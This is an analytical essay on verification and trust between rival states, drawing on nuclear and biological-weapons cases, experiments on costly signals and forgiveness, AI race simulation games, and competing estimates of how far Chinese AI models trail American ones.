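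The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments to North Korea in November 2002 to punish it for a uranium programme whose stage they did not know. On 12 December North Korea threatened to restart its frozen facilities and blamed the Americans for breaking the pact (NTI). It expelled the inspectors, extracted plutonium from about 8,000 stored fuel rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Supporters of the American decision say that continuing the shipments would have rewarded cheating. That is a serious point, but stopping them freed North Korea to extract enough plutonium for several bombs from rods whose individual locations inspectors had known. A party that detects a violation may do better to keep the parts of an agreement that still work while it disputes the rest.

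### Argentina and Brazil open their plants

Argentina and Brazil were rivals for influence in South America, and until the 1990s neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair. Two disclosures in the 1980s gave each government good reason to distrust the other. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had built in secret. In August 1986 the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts at a military site in the Cachimbo hills, reportedly dug for a nuclear test.

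President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina responded by inviting his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to Pilcaniyeu, the plant that worried Brazil most. Sarney went in July 1987, according to documents published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute. Alfonsín visited Brazil's own enrichment centre the following April. The governments also routinely warned each other before publicly announcing a nuclear advance. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the Cachimbo shaft. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA also inspects the plants.

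Argentina and Brazil began cooperating under military rule, so the popular explanation that democracy ended their suspicion does not fit the dates very well. Their military governments settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, according to an essay published by the LSE. American pressure on both countries' nuclear programmes helped draw them together, which fits Bennett's finding about outside threats. Civilian presidents, who replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, took cooperation much further.

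Low stakes probably mattered more. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, they had not fought each other since 1852, and neither depended on a bomb for its survival. If Alfonsín had trusted Brazil wrongly, Argentina would have had time to respond, so in Kydd's terms it needed less trust to take the risk. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* calls the presidents' decision a "leap of faith", but Washington or Moscow would have risked more by trusting the other.

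Personal contacts also helped reduce suspicion between Argentina and Brazil. In 2012, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler brought former officials from both countries together in Rio de Janeiro for an oral history. Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's nuclear energy commission recalled that diplomats had sought nuclear agreements while the dam dispute was blocking progress elsewhere. So engineers and officials already knew their counterparts when the presidents asked them to open their plants.

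It is harder to say how much the access itself achieved. A president on a guided tour cannot detect a hidden bomb programme, and regular inspections began only after suspicion had declined. But opening Pilcaniyeu was a credible signal, because Argentina exposed a technology it had gone to great lengths to hide, and Brazil reciprocated. Inspections then gave later governments fresh evidence after the presidents who trusted each other had left office. Most plausibly, a mild rivalry and low stakes made the first visit possible, and access to the sensitive plants made the improvement last, but one case is not enough to separate these causes with much confidence.

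The arrangement allowed both countries to keep secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges at a new plant in Resende, citing commercial secrecy. Brazil and the agency settled on partial access, and Argentina did not conclude that Brazil was building a bomb.

### Which features an AI programme shares

The table compares the cases on features that affected what outsiders could learn.

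| | Soviet biological weapons | North Korea | Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dual use** | The equipment also makes vaccines and drugs | Enrichment makes reactor fuel or bombs, and a tunnel can hold anything | Enrichment makes reactor fuel or bombs |
| **Size of facilities** | Dozens of sites that could pass for civilian ones | Reactors are easy to see, but centrifuges fit in an ordinary building | A few plants, known by the late 1980s |
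| **Access** | Partial at civilian institutes, none at military laboratories | Monitoring at Yongbyon and visits to one suspect site | Reciprocal, including the enrichment plants |
| **Insiders who talked** | Pasechnik, Alibekov and others | Members of Khan's network | A newspaper exposed the shafts, and officials briefed their counterparts |

AI resembles biology most closely in its dual use. The visitors to Leningrad had to decide whether a milling machine was for salt or plague. An inspector in a data centre would face a similar problem with a training run that the owner described as medical research. AI companies also have reason to react as Pfizer did.

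AI programmes are easier to watch than biological ones because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as the Yongbyon reactor. But a government that relied on this could still repeat the mistake of watching plutonium while missing uranium. It might count the chips in a rival's biggest data centres and miss a small team elsewhere that had found a much more efficient way to train models.

Insiders could tell a rival about a hidden team, but the chance that one does depends on how many people know. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any given year. If all 4,200 employees of Vector had known its purpose, the chance of a leak within a year would have been about 98 percent. Because only 30 knew, it was 3 percent. A new training method, which only a few people may know, is therefore much less likely to leak than a large training run.

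The Soviet Union hid a big violation for 14 years after the ban took effect. American companies would probably struggle to do the same, because AI staff change employers often and more than a thousand of them publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would risk far more than an American one. Beijing may therefore learn more from American insiders than Washington learns from Chinese ones, and American officials could misread the silence as evidence of compliance or of concealment. Insiders can also be wrong or lie, as Curveball did about Iraq. Inspectors could check an informant's claims if an agreement let them visit the named site at short notice, without having to give up another site.

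## Experiments, surveys and simulation games

Case histories rarely show which of several causes made suspicion fade. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had low stakes, new presidents and access to each other's nuclear plants at about the same time. An experimenter can change one thing, such as a rival's message, and choose at random who sees it, so any difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. But most participants are students or members of the public, who aren't responsible for a country's security and don't see intelligence reports.

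### Taking the rival's point of view

If governments misjudge each other because they forget how they look from abroad, an obvious remedy is to imagine the rival's position. According to the journal blog article *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this idea influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic US administrations.

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested perspective-taking as a remedy, using matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Respondents in both countries showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma, more so in China. Taking the other side's perspective did change which policies people wanted, but often towards escalation.

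The effect depended on what people already believed. An American who imagines that China's leaders are frightened may favour restraint, while one who imagines that they are ambitious may decide that only firmness will work. Perspective-taking can also alarm someone who does it well. An official who thinks hard about how a Chinese minister would respond to American chip rules might conclude that the minister would start a secret programme. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers and security practitioners, likewise warns that it can make a conflict worse.

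Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking*, tested other supposed remedies in parallel survey experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the threat people perceived either.

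This is weaker evidence against Jervis and Glaser than it may seem. They argued that it helps if observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and a reminder in a survey does not make the weapons easier to tell apart. The result is evidence against the idea that governments could calm their publics just by explaining the security dilemma.

### How audiences receive conciliatory signals

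Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, asked whether people interpret a costly signal the same way. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signals widened disagreement among Americans.

Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of looking harder for faults in unwelcome evidence. Some of the gap could arise without it, since two people who start with different levels of trust can reason correctly about the same evidence and still end up further apart. Either way, a concession that satisfies moderates in Washington may do little to persuade the people who most oppose an agreement.

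People seem to need much less proof of hostility than of conciliation. Kim's survey experiment *Quick on the Draw* (2022) found that Americans saw mobilising a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory. If people judge AI programmes in the same way, opening one data centre could undo the reassurance gained by closing several.

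Being stronger may not make people feel safer. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* reports American experiments in which people perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was declining. In Cold War documents, a stronger sense of American power was also associated with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. The documents show only a correlation, but together with the experiments they cast some doubt on Amodei's hope that a wider American lead would leave more room for negotiating limits on AI.

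*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026), a survey of people closer to policy, found more room for reassurance, though not among policymakers. The survey, conducted in December 2022, covered 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 American foreign policy experts. The experts included 255 policymakers who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term. Respondents rated the threat from China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of foreign infrastructure projects, from 0 to 6. The policymakers' average rating was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the averages for think tank researchers, academics and the public.

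Before giving their ratings, respondents read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the programme overstated. Some, chosen at random, also read one of three reasons.

| Reason given | Who reacted | Change in perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts, a costly signal | Think tank researchers | −0.50 |
| The programme benefits everyone, including the United States if it joins in | Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts | About −0.53 |
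| The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism of China is unfair | Policymakers and the public | About +0.23 |

No message reassured the policymakers. The appeal to fairness made them feel more threatened, though Chinese officials often use that argument. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who don't regard China as an equal may hear a demand for fairness as a challenge to American primacy.

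Some of the effects on smaller groups may be due to chance, since three messages and four main groups already make 12 comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test would still be 46 percent. Debt relief is also a smaller sacrifice than admitting inspectors to a laboratory, so the survey does not show that policymakers would ignore a larger sacrifice.

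The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports a survey that was under way in China in May 2025, when the US and Chinese governments agreed in Geneva to lower tariffs. This allows a comparison of responses before and after an actual de-escalation. The share of Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a friend rose from 13 percent before the deal to 20 percent afterwards. That is a large relative change for a tentative deal, but four in five still did not choose the friendly answer. Some of the rise could also reflect differences between the people interviewed before and after.

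The effect might be smaller for an AI agreement. In the same survey, 56 percent of Chinese respondents called trade and economic ties the most important basis for the relationship, so a tariff deal addressed what they cared about most. The two publics also differ on world leadership, a goal both governments connect with AI. In a 2023 survey, 66 percent of Americans wanted their country to share leadership with others and 22 percent wanted it to dominate, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*. The Chinese public was more divided, and many favoured a dominant role for China.

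### Building and repairing trust in the laboratory

Unlike surveys, which record opinions, laboratory games attach consequences to mistakes. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, used such a game to test Kydd's theory of costly signals. Each player was either a security seeker or hostile, and knew their own type but not their partner's. Each pair played two rounds with different amounts at stake, and in each round both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate.

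Yoder and Haynes illustrate the game with simple payoffs. Two security seekers get 2 points each if both cooperate, and a security seeker who defects alone gets 1. A hostile player gets 1 point from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting alone. Players of either type lose 1 point if they cooperate alone and get nothing if both defect, so a hostile player always prefers to defect.

Cooperation in the first round is a reliable signal only if the stakes tempt hostile players to cheat without deterring security seekers from cooperating. With these payoffs, the first round has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second if initial trust is 0.2, and between 20 and 25 percent as much if initial trust is 0.1. Suitable stakes exist however low trust is, as Kydd argued, but the range narrows as trust falls, which makes it easier to set the stakes too high or too low.

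The players behaved partly as the theory predicts. Pairs of security seekers found each other most easily when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than they should have, even in the best conditions, and low initial trust did more harm than it does in Kydd's model. Players still had a good deal of doubt about their partners after cooperation.

This complicates Amodei's plan to start with narrow AI agreements and move on to harder ones. A ban on helping terrorists to make viruses may be too easy a first step, because even a hostile government would obey it for its own safety. Its compliance would be weak evidence that it would also obey a limit on the speed of AI development.

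In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied broken trust using a repeated game in which participants could pass money to a partner and hope to get some back. Trust recovered after untrustworthy behaviour if the partner then behaved well consistently, and it recovered faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived the participant, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and consistent good behaviour.

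The difference matters for governments that have something to confess. Iraq had to admit to years of lies as well as to banned weapons. A company that accidentally breached an AI agreement would probably recover its reputation more easily if it reported the breach before anyone asked. However, the players in the experiment could see whether their partner was now behaving well. Outsiders often cannot see this with AI programmes, so even an honest offender could take much longer to recover its reputation.

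### What forgiving strategies gain and risk

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how people respond when a move that looks hostile may be a mistake. They had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money with anonymous partners. Each match had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main versions, the computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing each intended move. Players knew the error rate but not whether a partner's hostile move was deliberate.

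A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner more than that. When the partner gained 1.5 times what the player lost, players cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. In the versions where the partner gained between 2 and 4 times as much, they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent.

People were more patient when errors were possible. In the version with the largest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues looked at matches in which both players had cooperated until one defected. Without errors, the other player still cooperated in the next round 42 percent of the time. This rose to 77 percent with an error rate of 1 in 16, and was 66 percent with a rate of 1 in 8. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

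Patient strategies scored better when there was enough to gain from cooperation. The table shows each strategy's expected points per match against the mix of strategies people used.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 2 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after any defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
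| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 29.7 |
| Defect once at the start, then retaliate only after two in a row | 1.9 | 9.1 | 29.7 |

When the benefit was largest, a player who never forgave earned about a fifth less than one who waited for a second defection before retaliating. When it was smallest, the patient player did worst of the five, because too many partners were cheating on purpose. Forgiveness is therefore a good policy only if enough others want to cooperate, and suspicious rivals disagree about whether they do.

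A patient strategy can also be exploited. A partner who defects every other round never defects twice in a row, so the patient player never retaliates. In the version with the largest benefit, ignoring errors, such a partner would average 7 points a round and the patient player 2, while steady cooperation would give each of them 6. Hardly any of the Harvard players tried this, but a government with professional planners would have longer to think of it. An AI agreement could reduce the danger by counting alarms over several years instead of waiting for two in a row.

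In the three versions of the game with larger benefits from cooperation, between 9 and 16 percent of players defected in more than 85 percent of rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players may have expected everyone else to defect, and had little chance to learn otherwise because they almost never cooperated. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make them more likely to cooperate in the next match. Expecting everyone to defect was a mistake, and with the largest benefit, always defecting earned 29 percent less than waiting for two defections before retaliating.

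FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded. But the experiment's players knew exactly how often errors happened, whereas officials have to estimate the error rate of their own intelligence and may underestimate it. A single defection also could not end a match, while a party to an AI agreement may fear that one missed violation would decide the race.

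### Simulated AI races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. Such AI would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. In each turn, every team chose its research and policy actions without knowing the others' choices, and could keep its own secret afterwards. A facilitator decided what happened next, partly by rolling dice.

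Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat, and told it how hard cheating would be given the effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In almost every game, the team about to deploy the technology had a chance to delay for safety, but no team did.

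Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the games made them more worried about a military conflict over AI. They think the best outcomes need early trust-building and, eventually, treaties with rigorous verification. The games can show how an agreement might fail, but not how likely it is to fail. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They worked largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

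The rules also encourage cheating. Teams have victory conditions, and the game ends around when somebody builds the decisive technology, so a team that cheats on the last turn faces no later consequences. The Harvard players, in contrast, never knew which round would be their last. Asking each team in private whether it wants to break a treaty may also prompt it to consider doing so.

The behaviour of the teams playing China is weak evidence of how Beijing would act. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. The facilitators observed that the China teams usually acted more consistently than the United States teams to reduce catastrophic risks. This may mostly reflect how people interested in AI safety imagine the Chinese government.

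The facilitators also did not report how often players suspected cheating that had not happened. In a game with so much real deception, suspicion would often be right. To study misperception, a designer could tell each team privately whether it was free to cheat, send every team imperfect intelligence reports and compare the teams' accusations with what had happened. The results would be more useful if Chinese and American players took part, and if some games continued long after the first alarm.

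### From students and online samples to officials

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two make decisions. Many of the differences in their opinions come from elites' personal characteristics, such as their backgrounds, and not from their expertise. This is compatible with Lin and Ralston's finding that policymakers felt more threatened by China, since two groups can start with different beliefs and still respond to evidence in similar ways.

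*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) supports this. It found that costly signals changed how both Israeli legislators and the public judged a country's resolve, its willingness to stand firm. How credible the legislators found a signal depended on their general attitudes to foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. However, signals of resolve are threats, and people may find a threat easier to believe than a reassurance.

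Officials usually judge a rival in committees, which may make first impressions harder to change. In a large experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (*Diplomacy by Committee*, 2025) found that groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. Three earlier experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, and that a group's diversity made little difference. So a government could not count on committee discussion to remove members' errors about a rival's compliance.

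Foreign policy professionals face career pressure that online volunteers don't. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals about China. Opinions varied widely, but many participants spoke of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. An analyst who privately thinks a Chinese company is complying may therefore have reason to keep quiet, and colleagues would not hear the evidence most likely to correct a false alarm.

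Intelligence reports give officials facts that students lack, but they also give officials more to misjudge. A survey respondent can accept that a rival has withdrawn troops, while an official has to decide whether to believe the report, whether the troops might return and what other agencies have missed. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's study of national security officials, in which statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

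## Observation: how the United States and China judge each other's AI

The overconfidence that Friedman found among national security officials could be damaging in AI policy, because much of that policy depends on the size of the American lead over China, which is very hard to measure. Published estimates from late 2026 range from a few percent to at least a year. Most of them are defensible because they measure different things.

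### Estimates of the gap

Most comparisons use the best open-weight models to represent China. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Chinese companies publish most of their strongest models this way, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight score on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot AI of Beijing, had the best open-weight score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached it 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison in October for cybersecurity alone.

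Other sources compare scores instead of dates. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, part of an American financial news company, so it was not only a Chinese claim. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a much wider gap in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, published ratings from Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models.

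*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, took Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months and added two months to account for American companies' internal models. President Trump has simply said that the United States is "at least a year" ahead.

| Date (2026) | Source | Measure | Result |
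|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Trump | His own judgement | At least a year |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI's average, plus an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 months |
| 9 October | China Daily | Difference in performance, from Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 percent |
| October | Barry | Cybersecurity tests, best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 65 against 47 points |
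| Late November | ITHome | Arena user votes, top model of each country | 1527 against 1488 points |
| 3 December | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best open-weight model | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The scoring method alone can make the same two models look close or far apart. Tom's Hardware and Raschka both compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2, using numbers from the same company. Kimi scored 28 percent lower than Fable on the Intelligence Index, but 8 percent lower (337 against 368) on the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Arena's users rated Fable only 19 points higher, which means about 53 percent of them would prefer it in a direct comparison.

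Artificial Analysis also changed its Intelligence Index during the autumn. On 1 September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but the new version of the index also added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. A few of the 18 points depend on the effort setting of the leading model, Fable 5.2. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads only at maximum effort, and that one step lower it ties with its closest rivals at 62.

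A difference in scores is also distinct from a difference in time. On Raschka's scale, 8 percent corresponds to three months, so China Daily's 3 percent, which sounds like equality, would be about a month if scores rose steadily. The gap in time also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Two officials who each quoted one of these figures would seem to disagree about China, even though the figures differ only because they were calculated on different dates.

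The choice of test matters even more. In July 2026 an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, came first on Arena's coding leaderboard. That month the American and British governments tested its ability to exploit software flaws (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The test used 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases and K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the figures suggest.

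None of these tests covers internal models. A forum post from May 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at less than two months for released models, but at about six months when it included Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since February. ChinaTalk's allowance of two months is a personal estimate, and it assumes that Chinese companies release their models soon after finishing them. That may change, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If Beijing kept its best model secret, American analysts who relied on public models would underestimate China and have no sign of their mistake.

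Trends are no more reliable than single scores. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted this result because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On that day, Raschka's measure still put the gap at 93 days.

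### How much of China's ability is borrowed

The American government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If much of China's progress comes from distillation, a Chinese model's score is a poor guide to what its maker could do alone.

ChinaTalk describes the most detailed estimate, which comes from the Washington think tank IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. From fairly limited evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments, IFP estimated that distillation lets the Chinese companies close about half of that gap, or 6.5 months.

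The estimate is sensitive to the assumed American advantage in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that advantage at about nine to one. This ratio and the one used in the estimate may measure different things, but the difference between them shows how uncertain the advantage is. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, a ninefold advantage would give a lead of about 10 months instead of 13. With an actual gap of 6.5 months, distillation and all other Chinese shortcuts would then explain less than four months of the difference.

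Even a single case, such as Kimi K3, is hard to settle. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Claude Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 appeared, which left little time to collect its answers and use them in training. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi judged that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, also sees real innovation in the Chinese models (Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*).

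American companies have since made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and users can still see the code and commands a model produces.

If Chinese progress depended on distillation, the new defences should slow it, but Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power at almost the same time. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth. If the gap widens in 2027, analysts will struggle to tell which measure caused it. An American official could credit the defences against distillation and conclude that Chinese engineers have few ideas of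 their own, when they may only be short of chips.

### Two surprises: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Western observers disagreed about whether China was seriously competing in AI. *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (The Diplomat, 2023) argued that China had little hope of overtaking the United States in language models and little interest in doing so. In 2024 the essayist gwern made an extreme case against Chinese AI to counterbalance the more common alarm that China was six months behind and about to leap ahead.

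DeepSeek said that it had trained its model for about $6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The comparison is also apt because Sputnik helped to start the missile gap scare.

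People who concluded that China had caught up were wrong. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the best public closed model at its release, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Those who had dismissed China were also wrong. The alarmists whom gwern was answering were about right on the size of the gap, at least for released models, and were wrong only about the coming leap.

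American confidence had recovered by early July 2026. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria recalled that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead for months, until Moonshot's K3 model shattered "that illusion". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world.

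Washington reacted within days. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, argued that the United States could not risk slowing its developers with too much regulation (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The government also considered banning open-weight models but decided against it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had prompted a year's worth of policy debate in one news cycle.

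The excitement faded quickly, and K3 turned out to be further behind than it first looked. Semafor's verdict after a week was "meh", and the government test contradicted Moonshot's claim of parity, at least in cybersecurity. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth place because American companies had released newer models. But K3 was much more useful than its predecessor. Cloutier and colleagues found in August that it could do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic, which nobody had said of R1.

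The surprise may have been avoidable. Thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. China's lag behind the United States grows every day between Chinese releases, so an observer can easily mistake an ordinary wait for a widening American lead, and the next release for a sudden leap. Officials who followed the trend line would have expected a model about as good as K3 at about that time.

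### Six reasons Americans fear losing

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, asked why Americans keep fearing a Chinese victory when general tests have consistently put China months behind. Qian attributes the fear to six perceptions that those tests do not address. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern outputs (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy, known as diffusion). In Qian's view, Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities, and treat single examples as typical.

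The figures on inputs are fairly convincing. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although the few famous ones who returned to China get more attention. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. China also has plenty of surveillance data, but companies in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Recent gains come increasingly from later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese companies still often buy.

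Other sources support Qian on commercial success and the use of open-weight models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter does not count people who use ChatGPT directly. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. The same source also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

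Some experts still consider the gap dangerously small. Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, called it "narrow and fragile" in September. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing told China Daily that the gap, which was two or three years wide before DeepSeek, had shrunk to two or three months. Zhang's figure is close to Raschka's for released models, so Qian's opponents have some evidence for their view.

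David Sacks is a harder case for Qian because correcting his facts would not change his mind. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", which is about what most tests show, and concluded that every month counts. Qian partly anticipates this by arguing that the real question is how far ahead the United States should be. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how big it had to be.

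That vagueness is a serious weakness in the case for getting further ahead first, since people can always use a goal without a number to justify more delay. But Qian goes too far in treating the fear as mainly psychological. Someone who believes the loser of the race will be at the winner's mercy can accept every figure in Qian's article and still want a bigger lead. Qian also judges each Chinese advantage by whether it would matter during a limited period of pacing, but electricity might matter much more if a slowdown lasted long enough for China to make its own advanced chips.

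### What the gap would be if American companies slowed down

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December, Joachim Schaeffer and a pseudonymous co-author argue that today's gap doesn't show whether the United States could slow AI development without losing its lead (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026). They divide Chinese capability into what China produces from its own chips, talent and data and what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If American companies slowed down, the second part would grow more slowly too.

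Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its companies then slow to half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If China kept up its full pace, it would make 12 months' worth and reduce the gap to one month. If half of China's usual progress came from following the Americans, and that half also slowed to half speed, China would make nine months' worth and the gap would be four months.

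The second result may be too optimistic for the first year. After the leader slows down, a company seven months behind can still copy seven months of published American work. The slowdown would affect the follower more as it ran out of work to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all, and concludes that a moderate slowdown would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

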